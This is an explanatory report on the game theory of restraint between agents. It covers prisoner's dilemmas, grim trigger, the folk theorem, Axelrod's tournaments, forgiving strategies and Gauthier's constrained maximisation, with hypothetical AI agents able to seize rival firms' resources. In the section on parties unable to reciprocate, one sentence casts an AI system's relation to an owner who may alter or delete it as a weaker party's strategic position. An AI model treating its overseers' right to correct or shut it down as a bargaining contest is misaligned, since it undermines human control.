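# Conditional and Unconditional Cooperation: When Restraint Holds Between Parties Who May Not Share the Rule

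## The problem of giving up an option that the other side may keep

Two parties can often both gain if each gives up an option it would like to keep, such as attacking, cheating or taking. In game theory, giving up such an option is called cooperating, and using it is called defecting. Cooperation is conditional when a party offers it only to those who meet some condition, such as past cooperation or a matching commitment, and unconditional when the party offers it regardless of what the other side is or does. Philosophers, economists and students of international relations have long argued over which kind lasts, and designers of AI agents now face the same question.

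Suppose two software agents manage money and computing time for rival firms. Each has found a way to seize what the other holds, but they exchange messages and agree not to do it. No court will hear of a breach, and each must choose before learning what the other has done. One of them may never have meant to keep the agreement, or may think that it covers money but not idle computing time. Language models already write each other promises of this kind. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces messages from models playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate freely and no rule holds them to their word. Some propose formal non-aggression pacts. The model playing France, for instance, writes to Turkey that their immediate goals do not conflict and offers "a formal pact of neutrality".

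### A single encounter

If the two agents meet only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied this game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners tempted to confess. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff T, and the cooperator gets the "sucker's" payoff S. Two cooperators get the reward R each, and two defectors get the punishment P each. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. From here on, we use the usual numbers, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell in the table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

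| | Second agent holds back | Second agent seizes |
|---|---|---|
| First agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent seizes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent holds back, the first gets 3 by holding back and 5 by seizing. If the second agent seizes, the first gets 0 by holding back and 1 by seizing. Seizing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant choice for the first agent, and the same is true for the second. Both seize and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, this argument requires each agent to know only its own payoffs. Both agents seizing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice alone.

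Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting, greed and fear. With the payoffs above, greed applies when an agent is sure the other will show restraint, because it still gains 2 by seizing (T − R). Fear applies when it is sure the other will seize, because it avoids losing 1 by seizing too (P − S). Some related games involve only one of these motives. The Stag Hunt involves only fear, since nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so a credible promise of restraint is enough to secure cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a promise removes the fear but not the greed.

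The same conflict appears in groups of any size. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined a social dilemma by two properties: each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting, no matter what the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of his examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon. Each resident does better by driving, because one car adds almost nothing to the smog and a cyclist has to breathe everyone else's exhaust. But they would all breathe more easily if they all cycled. Dawes deliberately defined the dilemma by external payoffs such as money or safety. People also care about other things, and many would not rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it, so a situation whose external payoffs form a dilemma may not be a dilemma for the person choosing.

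### Repeated play

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that the hundred rounds made up one long game rather than a hundred separate ones. He also distinguished a series of known length from one in which another round was always possible.

A known length causes trouble. In round 100 there is no future left to protect, so both players defect. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect there as well, and the argument runs back to the first round. Real players seldom reason this way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they behave much the same in long games of fixed and of uncertain length, apart from the last few rounds. The argument does fail outright, though, if no round is known to be the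 last. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. (A player who is certain of another round but values its payoffs at only δ times today's faces the same arithmetic.)

Now suppose both agents follow the rule that game theorists call grim trigger: hold back until the other side seizes, then seize in every round for ever after. An agent that keeps to this rule against another that does the same expects

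R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that seizes now gets T once. From then on it faces permanent defection, to which its own best reply is to defect, so it expects

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, derives the same value from the same numbers. Seizing brings 2 points more than restraint today and 2 points fewer in every later round, so it gives no advantage overall once the agents can expect at least one later round on average. At δ = 0.9, steady restraint is worth 30 points and seizure 14. At δ = 0.25, restraint is worth 4 and seizure about 5.3.

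The threat also has to be one that a player would carry out. This threat meets that condition because once both sides defect for good, neither can gain by being the only one to stop. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, adds that the rule works only if a defection by either player switches both of them to defection. If each player watched only the other's record, a player who defected by accident would go back to cooperating in the next round, against an opponent who would never cooperate again.

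Permanent punishment is a drastic response to one breach, and Baumann argues against it for artificial agents because it rules out any later repair. Shorter punishments need a longer future to sustain cooperation. In the lecture notes, δ must be at least about 0.618 for a two-round punishment and about 0.544 for a three-round one. The notes use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the same thresholds hold for the payoffs here because in both games the gain from one defection equals the loss from one round of punishment.

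### What the folk theorem allows

Grim trigger supports many arrangements besides steady cooperation. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anybody had published it. Take any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than P. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair. The proof for the prisoner's dilemma is short. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages, and any departure sets off permanent defection. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this form of punishment to James Friedman and prove a more general version of the theorem, in which players who fail to punish a breach face punishment themselves.

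Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Both agents might hold back in two rounds out of three, while in the third the first agent seizes and the second lets it. They then average about 3.7 and 2 per round, more than the 1 each would get from constant seizure. If the interaction is likely to last long enough, the second agent therefore does better by accepting this arrangement than by ending it.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, because holding back gains nothing if the other side will seize in every round regardless. A long future therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, and two patient agents that begin by distrusting each other can go on defecting forever. A short future allows fewer equilibria. In Fudenberg and Maskin's numerical example, constant defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, and many others appear at exactly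 1/2. With the payoffs used here, steady mutual restraint also needs δ ≥ 1/2, since no punishment can push a player below P, but at somewhat lower values the agents could still take turns seizing and being seized from. The agent whose turn it is to lose expects 5δ/(1 − δ²) by going along and 1/(1 − δ) by refusing, so this arrangement survives down to δ = 1/4. It gives the pair a combined 5 points a round, compared with 6 under mutual restraint.

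### Rejecting a norm, misreading it, being unable to return it

So far both agents have followed the same rule, and each has known that the other did. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm by three parts: the behaviour that complies with it, a test for whether someone has deviated, and the punishment that follows. Equilibria of repeated games fit this definition, and by the folk theorem there are very many of them. Two parties can fail to share a norm in quite different ways.

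One party may reject the rule, perhaps because it doesn't care about the other's losses or expects to be gone before any punishment arrives. Baumann notes that no method of learning or bargaining can reach a cooperative outcome against an opponent that always defects. The restrained party's strategy then determines only how much it loses. A grim-trigger player loses 1 point in the first round, compared with defecting from the start, and nothing after that. A player that cooperates in every round loses 1 point each time and gives the other side 5.

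Both parties may also want to cooperate but read the norm differently. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players must match each other's choice. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they fail to match, they get nothing. A player that wants the largest total will choose B, and one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose S. Both principles are reasonable, but if two firms train their agents separately, one on each principle, the agents will get nothing from each other, even though neither is trying to exploit anyone. Now suppose one agent borrows the other's idle computing time overnight, thinking this is allowed. Under grim trigger, that is enough to make the two agents seize from each other forever, even though each believes it kept its word.

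A party may also accept the norm and read it correctly but be unable to reciprocate. Sometimes it lacks control over its own side, like a government that signs a ceasefire its militias ignore. More often it is too weak for its restraint or retaliation to matter. We can roughly measure the effect of this weakness with the grim trigger condition. Let P′ be what the stronger party gets in each round after it defects, when the weaker party retaliates as hard as it can. The condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P′). If the weaker party can push P′ down to 2.5, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 0.8. If it can push P′ no lower than 3, the threshold reaches 1, and the stronger party does better by defecting however long the interaction is expected to last. An AI system that its owner may lawfully alter or delete is in roughly the weaker party's position toward the owner.

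These failures can look alike to the injured agent, which sees only that some of its money or computing time is gone. Retaliation may deter a party that rejected the rule for its own gain. But a party that thinks it complied will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, and a party with no control over its own side cannot respond to it at all.

### Withholding help and attacking

The word "defect" can also mean either withholding something or taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange in which Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting here means keeping one's own cap, so if both defect, each is exactly as well off as if they had never met. When the two software agents defect, each takes what the other holds, and the victim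 ends up worse off than if the other had never existed. This is aggression, which means harming another party or taking what it holds when it has not attacked first.

Treaties distinguish between promising not to attack and promising to help. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an aggressor facing two possible victims. A neutrality treaty between the aggressor and one victim raises the aggressor's cost of attacking that victim from c to c + γ, where γ is the penalty for breach. A collective-defence treaty between the two victims imposes the penalty γ on a victim that refuses to help the other. The neutrality treaty can also discourage help, because the victim that signed it incurs γ if it joins the other's defence and has less reason to fear being attacked next. This makes the first attack safer for the aggressor, so a treaty meant to prevent aggression can make it more likely.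 The paper compares this to the German–Soviet pact of 1939, which made the invasion of Poland look to Moscow like a limited war.

A party can therefore make its help conditional and its refusal to attack unconditional. In a variant called the optional prisoner's dilemma, each player may also walk away, and both then get a payoff O between P and R. Suppose O is 2 and an agent responds to seizure by ending all dealings for good instead of seizing in return. The other agent's payoff then falls from 3 to 2, whereas grim trigger would have cut it to 1, and the threshold for δ becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3. Withdrawal can thus sustain cooperation without any counterattack, given a somewhat longer future. It works only if walking away puts a party out of reach, which is true of trade in caps but often not of armies or of agents on a shared network.

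### Four positions

This report compares four positions on restraint. The first is to respond to how the other side has acted, as the strategy tit for tat does by repeating the other side's last move. The second is to judge a party by its disposition, meaning its settled policy for how to treat each kind of partner, and to show restraint only toward those committed to the same policy. The third holds that restraint lasts only where some power ensures that a party loses more than it gains by breaking the rule. The fourth is to refrain from aggression toward everyone, including those who reject the rule and those who could never reciprocate.

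## Answering conduct with conduct

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Its defenders like how little it requires. The two software agents must expect further dealings, recognise each other when they meet again and remember what happened last time, but they need not share any values or believe each other's messages. Axelrod (1984) made the best-known case for this view in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, concluding that cooperation depends more on the durability of a relationship than on trust.

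Axelrod's most striking example is the Western Front in the First World War. Small units that faced each other for months often avoided killing between the large battles, against their generals' orders, as long as the men opposite did the same. French soldiers handing over a quiet sector told the British that they fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. Commerce works in a similar way. When a large manufacturer of packaging materials inspected its records, it found that two-thirds of its customers' orders had no legally binding contract behind them. Buyer and seller kept their word anyway because they wanted to do business again. This cooperation can break down when the parties no longer expect to deal with each other, as Axelrod illustrates with firms close to bankruptcy. Once a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers claim that the goods are defective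 and stop paying.

### The two tournaments

The simplest reciprocal rule is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. To find out how well it and other rules do, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the same payoffs as here. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen entries. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, in games of 200 moves. In each game, two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program entered and won with an average of 504 points per game.

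A single property separated the good entries from the bad ones. Axelrod calls a rule "nice" if it is never the first to defect, not counting defections in the last move or two. The eight nice entries took the top eight places with between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest got 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, but the others kept setting off cycles of retaliation that they could not end. An entry called JOSS, for example, played tit for tat but also defected after one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves. In one game against tit for tat, it made its first unprovoked defection on move 6. Tit for tat defected in return on move 7, JOSS did the same on move 8, and the two continued to take turns defecting. A second unprovoked defection on move 25 then locked both programs into defection for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 to 236, but both scores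 were very low.

Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, finished last among the nice entries. The more forgiving tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have beaten tit for tat and won if anyone had entered it. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample program.

For the second tournament he gave all the entrants his analysis of the first. He also replaced the fixed ending with a 0.99654 probability that the game would continue after each move. Sixty-two entries arrived from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Anybody could have submitted tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came 24th. It did badly against entries such as TESTER, which defected on the first move to test whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner did, TESTER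 cooperated and then played tit for tat. If not, it soon began to defect on every other move, and since it never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats never punished it. TESTER came only 46th, because the points it gained against programs that were slow to retaliate did not make up for those it lost against the others.

Axelrod gives four reasons why tit for tat did well. It avoids trouble by never defecting first, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperating after one retaliation, and it is simple enough for the other side to see what it is doing and adjust. It never beats its partner in an individual game, because it always finishes level or one defection behind. It won on total points because its partners did well too. Rules that exploit others can eliminate the partners they depend on. In a simulation where each program's share of the population grew in proportion to its score,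 the only entry in the top fifteen that would defect first increased for about 200 generations. Then the programs it exploited died out, and by the thousandth generation it had too.

Axelrod shows that no rule is best against every opponent when the future matters enough. The best reply to constant defection is to defect, and the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate, so any first move is wrong against one of them. A tournament can therefore only measure how a rule does against a particular field. Axelrod tried six variants of the second tournament with very different mixes of entries, and tit for tat won five and came second in the other, which is good evidence that its success wasn't luck. But many of the entrants knew about tit for tat and designed their programs to get along with it, which a stranger with its own idea of the rules might not do.

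### How much future tit for tat needs

In the first section, grim trigger could sustain cooperation once the continuation probability δ reached 1/2, but tit for tat needs a higher δ. Because a tit-for-tat player remembers only one move, Axelrod could show that if neither defecting in every round nor alternating between defection and cooperation does better than steady cooperation, no other strategy does.

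Defecting in every round earns exactly what it earns against grim trigger, so it stops paying at the same threshold of 1/2. A player who alternates gets T while the partner is still cooperating, then S while the partner retaliates, then T again:

T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS) / (1 − δ²).

Steady cooperation gives R/(1 − δ), which is the same as R(1 + δ)/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good if R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or

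δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S) = 2/3.

Both conditions have to hold, so the threshold is 2/3. It is higher than grim trigger's because tit for tat resumes cooperation once the offender cooperates for a round, while grim trigger never does. The offender gains 2 extra points by defecting, loses 3 in the next round by cooperating while the partner retaliates, and can then repeat the cycle. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation about 7.8. At δ = 0.9, alternating is worth only 26.3 points, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

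When δ is above 2/3, tit for tat is worth obeying but its punishment is not worth carrying out, a flaw that grim trigger's threat did not have. Suppose the other agent, which also plays tit for tat, has just defected by accident. If the injured agent retaliates as its rule requires, it gets T now, S in the next round, T in the one after, and so on. If it lets the defection pass, both go back to R. This is the same comparison as before, so letting the defection pass is better above 2/3, and the two options are equal at exactly 2/3.

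### Mistakes

So far a tit-for-tat player's every defection has been intended and seen correctly. If two such players occasionally make a mistake, they do surprisingly badly. Suppose that in each round each of them has the same tiny chance of making the wrong move. Their game is then always in one of three phases:

- Both cooperate, and each gets 3. Any mistake starts a series of alternating retaliations.
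- They alternate, and each averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, peace returns. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both start defecting.
- Both defect, and each gets 1. Any mistake takes them back to alternation.

Alternation is thus as likely to end in mutual cooperation as in constant defection, and any mistake in either leads back to alternation. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. They average 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without mistakes. Two players who chose their moves by coin toss would also average 2.25. Making mistakes rarer does not help if the game is long enough, because the mistakes that end alternation or constant defection become rarer too.

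Axelrod noticed the problem and ran his first tournament again with a 1% chance that a player would misread any given move. Players defected much more, but tit for tat still won. Another misreading often ended its cycles of retaliation, and most of the other programs were even slower to return to cooperation. This result is weaker than it may look, since he had already concluded that nearly all of those programs forgave too little.

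One remedy is to forgive at random. A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also answers a defection with cooperation with some probability q. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed this rule in 1992. When the future counts for nearly as much as the present, the most forgiveness a player can afford is

q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The two terms correspond to two ways a partner could exploit forgiveness. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R, and loses R − S in the next round if it meets retaliation, which happens with probability 1 − q. It has no net gain as long as (1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, which gives the first term. A partner that defects constantly averages qT + (1 − q)P, and keeping that at or below R gives the second. With our payoffs the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive one defection in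 three. With a shorter future, the first condition becomes δ(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, so the limit drops to about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and to zero at δ = 2/3, which leaves ordinary tit for tat.

With q = 1/3, a mistake between two generous players leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. If mistakes are rare, both players average almost 3 points a round. But against a constant defector, a generous player averages 2/3 of a point instead of 1. The defector averages 7/3 instead of 1, which is still less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

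A different remedy is for a player to respond to its own payoff. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) write such rules as four probabilities of cooperating: after both cooperated, after only the partner defected, after only the player defected, and after both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), generous tit for tat is (1, q, 1, q) and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

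Suppose that two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident. It gets 5 and so defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both switch back, and cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection. But if the partner is an unconditional cooperator, it keeps cooperating, so the player keeps earning 5 and defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Since mistakes start these periods as often as they end them, the player ends up exploiting its partner half the time. It averages 4 points a round and the unconditional cooperator 1.5.

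The table compares the three rules in a very long game with very rare mistakes.

| Average points per round | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a copy of itself | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Against a constant defector | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| What that defector gets | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| With an unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against defectors because it goes back to cooperating after every round of mutual defection. With these payoffs, a single defection gains T − R = 2 points and loses R − P = 2 points one round later, so it is worthwhile whenever δ is below 1. The rule does better where cooperation creates more value. In the donation game that LaPorte and colleagues use, a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with b. The rule then deters a single defection if δ ≥ c/(b − c), which a δ below 1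 can satisfy if b is more than twice c.

### Grievances carried from one game to another

Mistakes can also come from outside the relationship. A firm's agent may deal with dozens of others, and what one of them did may affect how it treats the next. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models this by giving each player a separate memory of every partner. Before each encounter, with probability γ, the player's memory of its most recent partner replaces its memory of the current one. If Charlie has just defected on Bob, Bob may then defect on Alice, who has done nothing to him.

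The researchers put one constant defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid of tit-for-tat players. Defection spread outward until nobody cooperated. Cooperation under tit for tat eventually collapsed at every positive value of γ and on every network they tried, because each undeserved retaliation created a new grievance. When the other 24 players used generous tit for tat with q = 1/3, the damage stayed close to the defector.

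More forgiveness is not always better, though. With crosstalk at zero, tit for tat had the largest advantage over a lone defector. As crosstalk increased, the best level of forgiveness rose and then fell. Past a certain point, the players could no longer stop defection from spreading and could only limit the defector's winnings. Having fewer connections also helped the cooperators. In a group of 15 generous players (q = 1/3) and one defector, the cooperators outscored the defector up to γ = 0.85 when each player dealt only with its two neighbours on a circle, but only up to γ = 0.41 when everyone dealt with everyone.

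### How success undermines reciprocity

Reciprocity has a further weakness that appears only when everyone is cooperating. If everyone plays tit for tat and nobody makes mistakes, nobody ever retaliates. An unconditional cooperator in that population gets 3 points a round like everyone else, and no one can tell the difference. Axelrod proved that no rule can invade such a population if δ is high enough, but by "invade" he meant doing strictly better than the residents. Unconditional cooperators do exactly as well, so their share can rise or fall by chance, which biologists call drift.

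Suppose that in a long game unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, the rest are reciprocators, and a constant defector arrives. The defector gets 5 points a round from each unconditional cooperator and about 1 from each reciprocator, so it averages about 1 + 4x. The reciprocators keep defection from spreading until x passes 1/2, when the defector starts to earn more than the residents' 3 points. If the reciprocators are generous and cooperate after a defection with probability q = 1/3, the defector gets 7/3 from each of them and the threshold falls to x = 1/4. Generosity solves the problem of mistakes, but it also means that less drift toward unconditional cooperation is enough to let defection spread.

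Mistakes make matters worse for ordinary tit for tat. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25, but an unconditional cooperator paired with one of them gets nearly 3 because it never retaliates. Unconditional cooperation then spreads because it is more successful, and no longer needs chance to do so. Win-stay, lose-shift players avoid this problem because they exploit unconditional cooperators after the first mistake, so those cooperators do badly and stay rare.

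Reiter and colleagues simulated players who imitated successful rules and occasionally tried new ones. Most of the time the population either defected or cooperated conditionally, but neither state lasted, because rules that did equally well, or almost, kept drifting in and opening the way for others. Cooperation can return the same way. Axelrod calculated that at δ = 0.9, a few tit-for-tat players in a population of constant defectors do better than the defectors if only about 5% of their encounters are with each other. Tit-for-tat players get 30 points against each other and 9 against a defector, while defectors get 10 against each other.

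### When the other side's moves are hidden

All of these rules assume that a player can see what its partner did. Often it can't, and sometimes it sees the move without knowing what harm it will do. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, suggested watching one's own results instead. Their agent tracks its average reward so far and cooperates as long as that average stays above

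(1 − α) × r(both cooperate) + α × r(only I cooperate),

where the two r's are the long-run averages the agent would get in each case and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. If the average falls below this line, the agent switches to its selfish policy. The partner can restore cooperation sooner by handing the agent some extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call giving flowers to apologise.

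They proved that, in the long run, if the partner always cooperates, both get the full reward of mutual cooperation, and if the partner's behaviour keeps the agent below the line, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. They then trained neural networks on a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if an agent lets it swim across, it matures and is worth 3 to the other. Agents trained only on their own reward caught everything. Agents that followed the outcome-based rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from taking full advantage of them.

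The rule fails when harm is rare but large. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. A partner got 3.3 points more by cooperating with the outcome-based agent than by defecting. When the penalty was changed to a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, which is the same on average, the partner got 5.7 points more by defecting in games of 1,000 time steps, because the agent often detected the harm too late. With a method that needed more computation and estimated the expected damage of each move as it happened, the partner still did better by cooperating, by 2.5 points. The proofs also assume that the long-run reward does not depend on where the game starts. This excludes attacks from which the victim never recovers, which many agreements on restraint are meant to prevent.

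### Reading motives from conduct

Tit for tat treats every defection alike, whether it was a mistake, a justified retaliation or a theft. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that tries to tell them apart. Their Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

its own payoff + B × the other player's payoff,

where B is the probability it assigns to the other player's having this same goal. At B = 1 it cares about the other player as much as itself, and at B = 0 it is purely selfish. It starts with B = 1/2 and updates by Bayes' rule after every move, allowing for the chance that the move was a mistake.

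Suppose each player in turn can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Suppose also that mistakes affect 2.5% of moves, and that the other player might instead be selfish or unconditionally generous. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives if 3B is more than 1, so it gives at first. If the other player then keeps its point for no reason, B falls below 5% and the giving stops. B falls much less if the other player keeps its point after being refused, since another Bayesian Reciprocator would have done the same. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to track what its partner can reasonably believe about it. The researchers made this manageable by having each pair of players compute a single shared set of beliefs from the moves both have seen.

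The Bayesian Reciprocator played games that changed every time, with different payoffs and numbers of options. Tit for tat cannot be applied in such games because no move is labelled "cooperate". In simulated evolution against selfish and unconditionally generous players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, it stayed ahead of the selfish players until mistakes affected about 30% of moves. Further simulations used the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay, lose-shift and several other fixed rules. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, constant defection won except when mistakes were rare and cooperation was very valuable. With it, cooperation survived at two to three times the error rate at which it failed under the fixed rules alone. The Bayesian Reciprocator responds more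 harshly to early mistakes than to late ones, much as people give extra weight to first impressions.

This improves on tit for tat but gives up some of what made reciprocity attractive. Tit for tat required no view about what the other side wanted, and anyone could understand it after a few rounds. The Bayesian Reciprocator uses conduct as evidence of a disposition, and it values only players that it infers share its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also gave it an advantage that real parties lack, because its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the simulation. An agent that kept a different agreement in good faith would fit none of those types, and a Bayesian Reciprocator would have to classify it as one of them anyway, quite possibly the selfish one.

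## Restraint only toward those committed to the same

The Bayesian Reciprocator needs several rounds to work out what kind of partner it has, so it helps little in a single encounter. If each party could read the other's disposition before acting, it could hold back toward a partner disposed to do the same and defect against anyone else, without needing a shared past or future. Unlike under reciprocity, a stranger may pass this test at once, while a party that has behaved well only because it feared retaliation would fail.

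### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier gave this view its best-known form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser takes whatever action brings it the most, given what it expects others to do, so in a single prisoner's dilemma it defects even when it is certain the other side will cooperate. A constrained maximiser cooperates with a partner it expects to cooperate, provided that both do better than they would by mutual defection and that the terms are close to fair. Toward everyone else it acts as a straightforward maximiser would. With our payoffs, a constrained maximiser gives up 2 points each time it declines to exploit a cooperator. Gauthier argued that it gains more than it gives up, because other constrained maximisers cooperate only with those who share its disposition.

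Whether he is right depends on transparency, meaning how well one party can read another's disposition before acting. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent: others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He scaled the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′ and being exploited 0. Three probabilities then matter:

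- r is the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximiser.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and so cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one wrongly expects cooperation, while the other reads it correctly and exploits it.

In all other cases both sides defect and get u′. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ when it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, and loses u′ when a straightforward maximiser fools it. It therefore expects

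u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when it meets a constrained one and fools it, so it expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger than the second. Cancelling u′ and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

If u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so two constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as one of them is to be fooled. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, the ratio must exceed 11. As r approaches 1, the required ratio falls toward 2.

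On this scale, our usual payoffs become u″ = 3/5 and u′ = 1/5. When r = 1/2, the threshold for p/q is 2.5. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximiser expects 1.7 in the original points while a straightforward one expects 1.4. With the same p and q, the two do equally well at r = 0.2, and the constrained maximiser does worse when r is lower. A few constrained maximisers among many straightforward ones face the same difficulty as Axelrod's few tit-for-tat players among defectors, and they can overcome it in the same way, by dealing mostly with each other.

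The condition also resembles one from repeated play. When nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, it reduces to q/p < (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. Grim trigger sustains cooperation only if 1 − δ, the chance that no further round follows, is no more than this same number. Defection can succeed in repeated play because the relationship may end before the punishment, and among constrained maximisers because the partner may misread the defector.

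If dispositions are completely hidden, a constrained maximiser that cooperates at all is as likely to do so with an exploiter as with its own kind. Then p/q is 1, and constraint cannot be advantageous, because the first term alone is always greater than 1. Gauthier concluded that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at detecting others' dispositions. They do, but straightforward maximisers have just as good a reason to become better at hiding theirs, and the argument does not show that detection will improve faster than concealment.

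### Whether the best disposition justifies the act

Suppose two agents have correctly recognised each other as constrained maximisers and must now act. They will never meet again. The first agent's action cannot change what the second has already concluded about it, and the first would get 5 instead of 3 if it seized. A critic can grant that the disposition was worth having, since it gave the agent this opportunity, and still say that acting on it now would be irrational.

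Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to harm a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. By analogy, it may be rational to become a constrained maximiser but irrational to act like one.

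Gauthier replied that we should assess the rationality of dispositions before that of choices. A disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and a choice is rational if it expresses such a disposition. Under this broad principle, whatever the man does after taking the drug seems to be rational. It is also rational to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter, if making the threat was a good bet at the time. In a 1994 article, Gauthier accepted the narrower principle that it is rational to keep to a plan only while doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. An agent that keeps its agreement gets 3, more than the 1 it would have got without one, so it should keep the agreement. Someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if they had never made it, so they should not carry it out.

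The narrower principle is more plausible because it protects promises without requiring pointless revenge. It will not persuade a critic who thinks that only the consequences of the present choice count, since by that standard the 2 extra points are decisive. The dispute is about what "rational" should mean. Whichever side won, agents built to keep their agreements would do better together than agents that were not.

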